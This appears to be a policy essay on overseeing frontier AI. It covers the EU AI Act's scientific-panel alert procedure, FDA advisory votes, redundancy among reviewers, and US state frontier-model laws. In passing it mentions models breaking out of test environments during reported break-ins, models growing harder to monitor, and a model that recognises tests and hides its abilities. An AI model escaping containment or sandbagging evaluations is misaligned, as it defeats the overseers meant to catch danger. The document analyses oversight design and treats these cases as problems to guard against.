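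The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

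The plaintiffs will first have to show that they can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. This became easier in 2023, when the California Supreme Court held that an organization can qualify if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The defendants may also argue that California has already decided how to regulate frontier models, because SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't forbid them to train the models. Judges can decline claims under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to make complex economic policy.

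If the case continues, a judge can decide whether a practice broke a particular law. Lawyers for the nonprofits could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which no citizens' assembly can do. The judge could also issue an injunction, an order backed by punishment for contempt.

Whether judges will halt a harmful activity depends largely on whether a legislature has already decided the underlying policy question. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter, because the Endangered Species Act did not allow the court to weigh the fish's survival against the money already spent. Congress exempted the dam the following year. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), neighbors of a New York cement plant proved that its dust and vibration were harming them. The state's highest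 court let the plant stay open if it paid them permanent damages, explaining that a lawsuit between private parties was a poor way to make policy on air pollution.

The AI suit looks more like *Boomer*, because no California statute bans superintelligence. A judge could find that a company deceived its customers about a known danger and still have no legal standard for how much danger is too much. An order to stop would also bind mainly the defendants, so developers in China and elsewhere could continue. The judge would also have to define "new model" precisely enough for a company to know whether its next update was allowed.

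The plaintiffs might do better to ask for an order stopping one practice that a judge finds unlawful, such as testing hacking agents with live internet access and inadequate containment. Such an order would be much easier to define and enforce than a freeze. Even without an injunction, the public could learn something from the internal documents about how companies have decided which risks to take, although the defendants would probably ask the judge to seal the most revealing ones.

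## How expert advice reaches the body that decides

An official who receives a warning from an expert can often file it and say nothing, whereas a judge has to rule on a lawsuit, if only to dismiss it. How much an expert's warning matters depends partly on rules that have little to do with its quality. These rules determine who may raise a matter, what form the advice takes, whether anyone publishes it, and whether and by when the decision-maker must answer.

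The EU's AI Act answers most of these questions for frontier AI, and officials began using their powers to enforce it in August 2026. The Act is too new to show how often a regulator follows its advisers, but there are decades of evidence on that from American drug regulation.

### Who advises and who decides under the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the decisions. Article 88 of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives it exclusive powers to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand information, access models to evaluate them and require a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

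The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on a warning from the Act's scientific advisers, but the Board cannot veto the action. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that in November the Board endorsed rules under which it will elect its own chair for a two-year term.

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026, for two years. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Most are academics, according to the Commission. Their nominee for chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the study that found few countries with stable incident reporting.

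The Advisory Forum is larger and more mixed, with 174 members from industry, civil society and academia. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them. In November the AI Office invited it to discuss AI companions and AI agents (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*).

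National authorities supervise most uses of AI in their own countries but cannot give orders to the developer of a general-purpose model. An authority that suspects a problem with the model behind a product can ask the Commission to use its powers or the Scientific Panel to help.

All these bodies can raise concerns with the AI Office, but only the Scientific Panel can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning that the office has to deal with by a deadline.

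### From one expert's concern to a measure

Suppose a member of the panel learns that a simple trick gets past a model's safeguards, so that customers can use the model to attack hospital networks. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies with such models have extra duties to assess risks and report incidents, so the second ground is useful when a company has not acknowledged that its model belongs in this category.

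The Act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Under the two laws, the member's concern would go through these steps:

1. The member starts preparing an alert. Article 7 of the regulation lets members do this at any time on their own initiative, so the AI Office cannot keep a subject off the agenda by declining to ask about it.
2. If the panel needs the company's documents, a rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) can ask the Commission to demand them under Article 91(3) of the Act. At least a third of the members, 20 out of 60, must authorize the request. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate.
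3. The panel votes. Article 18 of the regulation requires a simple majority of the members, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office evaluates the alert. Article 19 gives it two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take any measures. If it decides against them, it closes the alert.
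5. If the office goes ahead, it informs the Board and can use three articles of the Act. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, including members of the panel. Under Article 93 it can require the company to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The office can use these powers without an alert. An alert mainly makes it reach a decision within two weeks on a danger it might otherwise leave for later. The office can delay that decision by asking for more information, because the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. It has no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

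Thirty-one votes could be hard to collect quickly from 60 people with other jobs. If only 40 took part in a hurried vote, more than three-quarters of them would have to agree. To reduce this problem, the panel may include a silence procedure in its rules, under which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. A majority of all members seems a heavy requirement for a warning that only obliges officials to look into something, although a high threshold has some value because a false alarm could do a company a lot of damage.

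The rules on confidential documents also make the vote harder. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, of whom there are normally two, may see what the company hands over. The other members would have to vote based on their colleagues' summary, much as the public has to rely on METR's summary of what it saw at Anthropic. The Secretariat, made up of staff from the AI Office and the Commission's research center, appoints the rapporteur, so a member who starts an alert is not guaranteed to be among those who see the documents. The Commission also pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative is not paid for it.

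### Reasons and publication

The regulation treats an alert less generously than some smaller requests:

| What reaches the AI Office | Who must support it | Deadline | Does the office owe reasons if it says no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified alert | A majority of the panel | Two weeks | The regulation requires none |
| The panel's request for a company's documents | A third of the panel | Two weeks | Yes, to the panel |
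| A national authority's request for the panel's help | The authority | Two weeks | Yes, to the authority |

The AI Office must tell the panel why if it refuses to ask a company for documents. But the regulation does not expressly require it to give anyone its reasons for closing an alert about a model that a majority of the panel considers dangerous. This may be a drafting oversight, and the office could give its reasons anyway, but the panel could not insist on them.

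It is also unclear whether the public would learn about an alert. Under Article 12 of the regulation, the Secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" unless doing so would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. The article does not mention alerts. One could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, or that the drafters would have listed alerts if they had meant to include them.

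There are good reasons not to publish an alert on the day it arrives. Criminals could use the trick before the company has fixed it, and a company under suspicion could delete records. These reasons weaken once the office has decided. It could then publish the alert and its answer with the dangerous details removed, or at least the date, the model's name and the outcome.

The EU already does something similar for genetically modified food. Under a 2003 regulation, the Commission must produce a draft decision within three months of receiving an opinion from the food safety authority, EFSA. The Commission can disagree with the opinion, but it must explain any difference. The same duty for AI alerts would require the AI Office to write a few pages.

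### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began using its powers within weeks. In late August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had sent its first formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

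OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On October 9 the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the office's requests to the two companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether anyone in the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

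The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by early December, and its account of the panel's November meeting does not mention one. The panel may still have sent one, since the rules may not require publication. But so far the panel seems to have worked by helping officials write better questions. This was probably faster than an alert, and it made sense when the office was already investigating. It also left less of a record, so outsiders don't know which of the panel's suggested questions the office dropped.

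*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies' argument looks strongest for an unreleased model in a closed environment and weaker for a model they were already selling. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which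 arguably includes any test that reaches other people's computers. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the office might have no power to act when the panel warns of a danger during development.

Even with a clear legal basis, the office would need staff to evaluate what the panel sends. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit has about 40 people. In November, several nonprofits and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders for enough capacity to verify companies' claims. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

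The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, dealt mainly with other parts of the Act. The alert procedure appears to be unchanged, since artificialintelligenceact.eu described the original grounds and voting rule in July 2026. The omnibus postponed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring software. For example, some organizations that use these systems must now assess the effects on people's fundamental rights from December 2, 2027. The Commission also proposed that the AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervise many AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office may therefore have more to do with the same small staff.

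### Advisory votes and drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has consulted outside experts on new drugs for decades, mostly in public. When the evidence for a drug is hard to judge, the agency can call a meeting of an advisory committee, whose members are mainly physicians, scientists and statisticians. The committee hears from the company, FDA staff and members of the public. It then votes on questions the FDA has written, and members explain their votes.

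The FDA does not have to follow the committee's recommendation, but federal law gives the responsible official 90 days after the recommendation is made to tell the affected parties the final decision, or why there isn't one yet, and to document the rationale. Since 2007, the FDA has also had to explain any decision not to consult a committee before approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The AI Act has no equivalent of this second duty, so the AI Office can decide a difficult case about a model without explaining why it did not consult the panel.

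*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compares the votes of FDA advisory committees with the agency's later decisions. The FDA held 409 meetings of its human drug committees in those years. It approved new drugs after 97% of favorable votes and withheld approval after 67% of unfavorable ones. Across all the types of decision studied, including safety warnings and withdrawals, the agency's action matched the vote in 88% of cases.

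The FDA approves most of the drugs that committees consider, so it would agree with most favorable votes even if it ignored the committees. If it approved 80% of drugs regardless of the votes, it would appear to follow 80% of the favorable votes and only 20% of the unfavorable ones. Compared with those rates, its 67% agreement with unfavorable votes is more impressive than its 97% agreement with favorable ones. An unfavorable vote is therefore more informative about what the FDA will do, even though the FDA follows such votes less often.

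Some approvals after an unfavorable vote also reflect new evidence. In 2010 a committee voted 10 to 1 against flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. Its makers submitted more data, a second committee voted 18 to 6 in favor, and the FDA approved it in 2015. The first vote therefore isn't evidence that the agency ignored its advisers.

Agreement doesn't prove that the votes influenced the FDA, either. The committee and the agency's staff look at the same trials, and good evidence should lead both to the same conclusion. If each judged 90% of drugs correctly and they made their mistakes independently, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without either influencing the other. That is not far below the 88% that Daval and colleagues found. The FDA also decides which drugs go to a committee, writes the questions and prepares much of the briefing, so it probably has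 some influence on the committee.

The case of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how much the value of expert advice depends on the question the experts are asked. In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee considered whether one successful trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked, when another trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, by a different legal route that it had not asked the committee about. It reasoned that the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, and two congressional committees investigated. The investigation would have been much less likely if the vote had been secret.

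To measure how much advice influences officials, a researcher would need to know what they thought before they heard it. FDA staff usually publish their review shortly before an advisory committee meets, so a researcher can find cases where the staff leaned one way and the committee voted the other, and see who prevailed. The AI Office could make the same research possible by writing down its provisional view when an alert arrives and publishing it later.

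A committee can also lose influence because the agency stops consulting it. The FDA held 50 of these meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because the number was already falling. The rate of agreement would not reveal this, since an agency that consulted its advisers once a year and always followed their advice would score 100%.

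### Advice that nobody has to answer

The FDA's committees advise on a particular drug, and an official has to decide what happens to it. Much advice on AI is not tied to a decision like that. In November the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses of AI need stronger testing and that Europe must be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. This is sensible, but they did not ask for a decision about any one model or by any date, so the Commission could agree with all of it without changing anything.

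The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a much larger project with the same weakness. Its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They write an annual summary report for the Global Dialogue, where campaigners also want a citizens' track. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel describes the report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can say that a danger is growing but is not supposed to tell governments how to respond.

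Governments wanted this limit because many would not have supported a panel that could criticize their policies. A shared account of the evidence is still useful, particularly to governments that cannot afford an AISI. But no government or UN body has to reply to the report. If the panel warned next year that tests could no longer detect deception in frontier models, each government could reasonably expect another to deal with the problem.

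Scientists advising under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals are in a better position, because they know who will read their report, roughly when, and what decision it is for. Article 6 requires member countries to reassess their controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The countries must convene panels of experts at least a year before each reassessment, and the panels have a year to report. The countries set the limits themselves, and if they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers.

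No comparable treaty exists for AI, but a government could create part of this arrangement alone. The UK Parliament could require the AI minister to respond to each UN report within 90 days, saying which findings the government accepts and what it will do about them. The European Commission could ask its Scientific Panel whether anything in the report justifies an alert.

Until somebody does this, the UN panel can have an effect only by publishing. The same is largely true of any adviser without powers, so it matters when one stops, as CAISSI did with its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The official it advises may still receive everything, but a California agency, a hospital choosing software or a foreign government loses evidence it may have no other way to get, and outside specialists can no longer check that evidence for errors.

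The adviser's record also becomes impossible to check. If it had published a forecast that a model would soon be able to break into well-protected systems, people could see a year later whether the forecast was right and decide how seriously to take the next one. And if something goes wrong, nobody outside can tell whether the adviser missed the danger or the official ignored a warning, so the public may blame the wrong one. The British public learned in November how uncertain AISI was about controlling future AI because the prime minister, who could have kept its letter private, chose to read out part of it.

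## What happens when several bodies review the same question

A government can protect itself against an adviser who misses a danger, or an official who ignores a warning, by having another body review the same question. The political scientist Martin Landau defended this practice, which critics of bureaucracy often call waste, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The paper opens with an airliner that landed safely after its pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a faulty rudder.

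Landau argued that duplication can make government more reliable, although many administrators of his day thought an ideal government would have none. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by giving several machines the same data and accepting the majority's answer. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau as writing that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". Jonathan Bendor, who also studied redundancy in government, explained why with an example about car brakes, which appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in 100, and three all fail one time in 1,000.

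One government agency can also catch a fault that another has missed. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) imagine an offshore drilling regulator that neglects its safety standards. A Coast Guard inspector visiting the rig for other reasons might still find the fault.

### Three reviewers and three rules for stopping a model

Suppose that three bodies review every frontier model. Each misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The result depends heavily on how many of them have to object before a model is blocked:

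| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must agree to block | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to block | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can block a model, a dangerous model is released only when all three miss it (0.1³, or 0.1%), but the chance of blocking a safe model rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). If all three must agree to block, one reviewer's miss is enough to release a dangerous model, so together they catch fewer dangerous models than one reviewer would alone. Majority voting misses fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does.

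Whether a veto is better than majority voting depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. In the earlier release example, a dangerous model caused a loss 99 times the benefit of a safe one. With those stakes, giving each reviewer a veto is better than majority voting only if more than about 5% of the models under review are dangerous. If the loss is nine times the benefit, that threshold rises to about 36%.

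These figures apply only if a blocked model is never released. Suppose instead that a veto delays a safe model by a month, which loses a twelfth of its benefit, and that a month is long enough to confirm any real danger. If the loss from a dangerous model is 99 times the benefit of a safe one, the veto is then worthwhile even if only 0.4% of models are dangerous. This is a good reason to let any one reviewer impose a short hold but require two to agree before a model stays blocked. There is also reason to limit the number of reviewers with a veto, because ten of them would block 40% of safe models.

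### Reviewers who make the same mistake

In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. Engineers had thought this so unlikely that airlines taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that the engineers had not considered that the plane might fly through volcanic ash, which clogged all four engines at once. The crew restarted them at a lower altitude.

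This was a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. Downer gives other examples. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, a software error shut down the guidance computer and its identical backup within milliseconds of each other, and the rocket broke up. On a Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines on three engines without the seals that prevent leaks, so all three engines had the same fault.

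Three reviewers together miss many more dangerous models when some of their mistakes share a cause. Suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from one cause that affects all three. Then 2% of dangerous models get past everyone for that reason alone, and the reviewers' separate mistakes bring the total to about 2.1%, some twenty times the figure for independent reviewers with a veto. Adding a fourth and a fifth reviewer would hardly help, since the total could not fall below 2%, but halving the misses from the shared cause would reduce it to about 1.1%. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) notes that redundant components rarely fail independently, although adding one generally makes a system safer.

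Reviewers of frontier models have several causes of error in common:

- **Tests.** Evaluators who share one simulated hospital network also share its blind spots.
- **Company data.** Outsiders often depend on what the company recorded and chose to show them. If Anthropic had never found the transcripts missing from its first search for incidents, a regulator and an evaluator who both relied on that search would have made the same mistake.
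- **Experts.** Few people can do this work, and many of them know one another. Downer points out that engineers with similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs even when they work separately.
- **The model itself.** A model that recognizes tests and hides its abilities could fool everyone who judges it by its behavior.

Engineers try to reduce the chance that backups fail together by building them to work in different ways or use different information. US Navy navigators, for example, compare a position from satellite data with one from landmarks. For a frontier model, one body could test its behavior, another could examine its internal activity, and a third could read monitoring logs and interview staff. This would probably do more good than having three bodies run similar tests, but the reviews would still not be fully independent. Downer reports that in experiments,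 backups of different designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than they would have been if their failures were independent.

An extra safeguard can also cause accidents. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines that each fail on one flight in ten. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the plane is lost on 2.8% of flights. With four, it almost never loses all power, but more engines can explode, so it is lost on 3.9% of flights. Boeing used similar reasoning, with much smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

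When AI evaluators test models without safeguards, as AISI did with Mythos 5, each additional evaluator with that access adds another place where a model could escape or be stolen. Evaluators could reduce this risk by sharing one well-secured test site, but they would then all depend on the same equipment.

### When backup makes people careless

Unlike engines, reviewers know about one another, which can affect how carefully each one works. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding them could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards might also pay less attention because they expected their colleagues to notice an intruder, which Sagan called "social shirking". Managers who felt safer might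 take more risks. His example was childproof caps on aspirin bottles, which led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet.

Adding a reviewer can let more dangerous models through if all the reviewers become less careful. If two reviewers can each veto a model and each misses 10% of dangerous models, together they let through 1%. If a third joins and all three relax until each misses 25%, they let through 1.6%. Each reviewer's miss rate can rise to about 21.5%, more than double the original, before adding the third does net harm. These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent.

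The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an organization has too little backup or too much faith in it. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, blamed NASA's pursuit of efficiency, which they thought strips an organization of the spare capacity that protects it from mistakes. Sagan blamed overconfidence in a backup. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber O-rings to seal it. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would weaken the first. Four managers at the company that made the rockets had favored a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, which the cold also weakened.

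These explanations are compatible, since an organization that trusts its backups may see less need for other precautions. An AI company could make the same mistake by cutting its own testing because METR and AISI will look at the model later. The evaluators might also skip a basic check, assuming the company has done it.

Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, showed how much depends on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly as more are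 added. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to almost 100% and stays there even with many more guards.

Bunn also gave reasons why guards might do better in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A lone evaluator might similarly hesitate to contradict a large company but speak up once another evaluator has found the same problem.

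Later models support parts of Sagan's argument. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found that common-cause errors could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made those errors worse. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model, finds that free riding alone can make a system less reliable as backups are added. But both start from Sagan's assumptions, so neither shows how much real people shirk. Bunn wanted to measure this with data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already undergo.

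In the meantime, each AI reviewer could record its own conclusion before seeing the others', so that it has less opportunity to rely on theirs. Each could also publish a list of what it did and did not check. Neither step would take much effort.

### Overlapping legal authority

The calculations assume that everyone knows who can block a model. Government agencies often don't know who has that power, because their powers come from laws that different legislatures passed for different reasons. Freeman and Rossi argue that overlap in the US government is often an accident, and that Congress can end up with an arrangement nobody would have voted for as a whole. They cite President Obama's joke that the Interior Department handles salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department handles them in salt water.

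When agencies duplicate each other's work, a company may have to repeat work or meet incompatible requirements. Downer describes how the American and European aviation authorities applied an identically worded rule about keeping backup wiring apart, but the Europeans read it more strictly. Boeing had to redesign the wiring of its 747-400 late in the approval process and ended up with two versions of the aircraft.

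A field with several regulators can also have gaps. Before the 2008 financial crisis, five federal agencies supervised parts of American finance, but some institutions that were not banks were not regulated at all. Freeman and Rossi stress that when each agency is responsible for one part of a system, none may be responsible for a danger to the whole. An AI agent could escape from an internal test even if Britain's data, finance and online content regulators all did their jobs properly, because none of them covers such tests.

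Forum shopping means choosing the most convenient authority. In March 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its bank from one federal supervisor to another, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. That office got its funding from fees charged to the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. An AI company could do something similar if a review from any one of several evaluators or governments satisfied the law.

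Shared responsibility also makes it easier to shift blame. Freeman and Rossi suggest that members of Congress may like this, because they can take credit for popular decisions and blame agencies they don't oversee for unpopular ones. After an AI disaster, a company could truthfully say that an evaluator had reviewed its model. The evaluator could answer, just as truthfully, that it had only seen documents, and a state official that the law only required the state to receive reports.

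Merging the agencies doesn't necessarily solve these problems. The Department of Homeland Security combined the work of more than 40 agencies after the 2001 attacks, yet disputes over who should handle drug trafficking and immigration continued. Merging can also remove the benefits of overlap. Overlap provides a backup if one agency fails, and Freeman and Rossi say that it can also create useful competition and that lobbyists may find two agencies harder to win over than one.

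### How agencies coordinate

Freeman and Rossi prefer to keep the agencies and improve how they work together. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the federal government on its procedures, based a recommendation on their study. The main tools differ in how much freedom they leave each agency:

| Tool | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
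| Memorandum of understanding | Agencies agree in writing who does what and what they will share | In 1954 two agencies agreed that normally only one of them would act against a misleading drug advertiser | Courts generally can't enforce it |
| Lead agency | One agency runs the process for everyone | Nine agencies agreed in 2009 who would lead on power lines across federal land | The others may not cooperate |
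| Mandatory consultation | An agency must ask another before it acts | The EPA must seek the agriculture department's views on pesticide rules | It may be free to ignore them |
| Joint rules | Agencies write their rules together | Two agencies set matching standards for cars in 2010 | They have to agree |
| Concurrence | Each agency must approve | Two agencies must approve state plans for protecting coasts | Either can block the decision |

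In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits for power lines, and the agencies signed a memorandum the following year. The memorandum had little effect, and companies kept applying to one agency after another. A second agreement, in 2009, named the agencies that managed most of the land as leaders, set timelines and required a single set of records. But it was not legally enforceable, so an agency that disliked it could still delay.

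Consultation can give one agency considerable power over another's decision. Under the pesticide law, the EPA must publish the agriculture department's comments and its own response if the department replies within 30 days. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency that ignores the wildlife experts risks penalties and defeat in court, so their advice is close to a veto. The Federal Power Act falls between the two, requiring the energy regulator to follow other agencies' recommendations on hydroelectric dams unless it publishes findings that the recommendations conflict with the law. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator would need a legal reason, not just a written explanation, to reject a warning from AISI.

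Under the concurrence rule in the reviewer calculation, any one body can block approval. This rule suits cases where a mistaken approval would be much worse than a mistaken refusal.

Joint rules work best when agencies regulate the same product for different reasons. In 2007, the Supreme Court decided that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, which gave the EPA authority over cars that overlapped with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets fuel economy standards. The two agencies wrote their 2010 standards together so that a manufacturer could meet both with the same cars. California, which had its own limits, agreed to accept cars that met the federal ones.

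### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states now have their own laws for developers of frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all of them are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers required transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes so quickly. The main differences are in who supervises the companies and what each state adds:

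| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body that receives information | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency management agency |
| Distinctive feature | The earliest of the three laws, which the others largely follow | A specialized office that oversees developers and publishes annual reports | A compulsory outside audit every year |
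| Main duties begin | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The duplication looks manageable so far. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in a way that counts as a serious incident in both California and New York. California normally allows 15 days for a report, and New York 72 hours. The company can send both states the same report within 72 hours, so in practice the stricter deadline applies in both. Cases will be more awkward when an incident counts under one state's definition but not another's.

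The overlap also gives limited protection. All three states will rely heavily on documents that the company writes, and if the company fails to notice an incident, none of them is likely to hear about it. In the reviewer calculation, that would be a shared cause. The Illinois audit is the most useful addition because it brings in another person who can examine the company's own records. All three laws work mainly through disclosure and fines, so even if officials in all three states were alarmed by a release, they might still be unable to stop it.

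The states could coordinate without waiting for Congress. They could sign a memorandum committing to a single incident form and a secure way of sharing reports, although some might first have to change their confidentiality rules. They could also name a lead state for each company. State insurance regulators already do this for large insurance groups, and they generally accept financial examinations by an insurer's home state if that state meets common standards. California would be an obvious lead for most frontier developers because they are headquartered there. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules, and the legislature could extend this to reports under other states' laws.

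### Fragmentation and learning

AI companies and their allies complain that state laws are becoming a patchwork. A company that offers one model nationwide would have to follow up to 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and forms, and its lawyers and engineers would spend time on paperwork instead of safety. A state with strict rules could also end up deciding what people in other states can use, although those people never voted for its legislature.

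The complaint is weak against the three existing laws because their heaviest duties apply only to the largest frontier developers, for which two more reports are a small expense. It would be much stronger if twenty states passed laws with different tests, or if one state required a company to publish details that another told it to keep secret. Even two authorities and one rule were enough to cause Boeing trouble with the 747-400.

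Supporters of state laws reply that states learn from one another. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in 1932, writing that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Illinois took California's general approach and added audits. If the audits turn out to be expensive and uninformative, other states can leave them out, and only Illinois will have an audit requirement to repeal.

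But a developer will probably write one safety framework that satisfies all three states and train the same models for everyone, so researchers won't be able to compare the safety of models in Illinois with that of models in California. States can still learn what an audit costs, whether auditors find problems that the company missed, and whether officials act on the reports they receive. Those lessons are useful, but they don't establish which rules make a catastrophe less likely.

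### Federal attempts to preempt state law

Congress could end the patchwork of state AI laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025, President Trump tried to reduce the patchwork without Congress. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones.

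The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption effort since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. Its argument about the president is strong, because an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. An agency can override one only if Congress has given it the authority, so EPIC's claim about agencies depends on the statute the agency uses.

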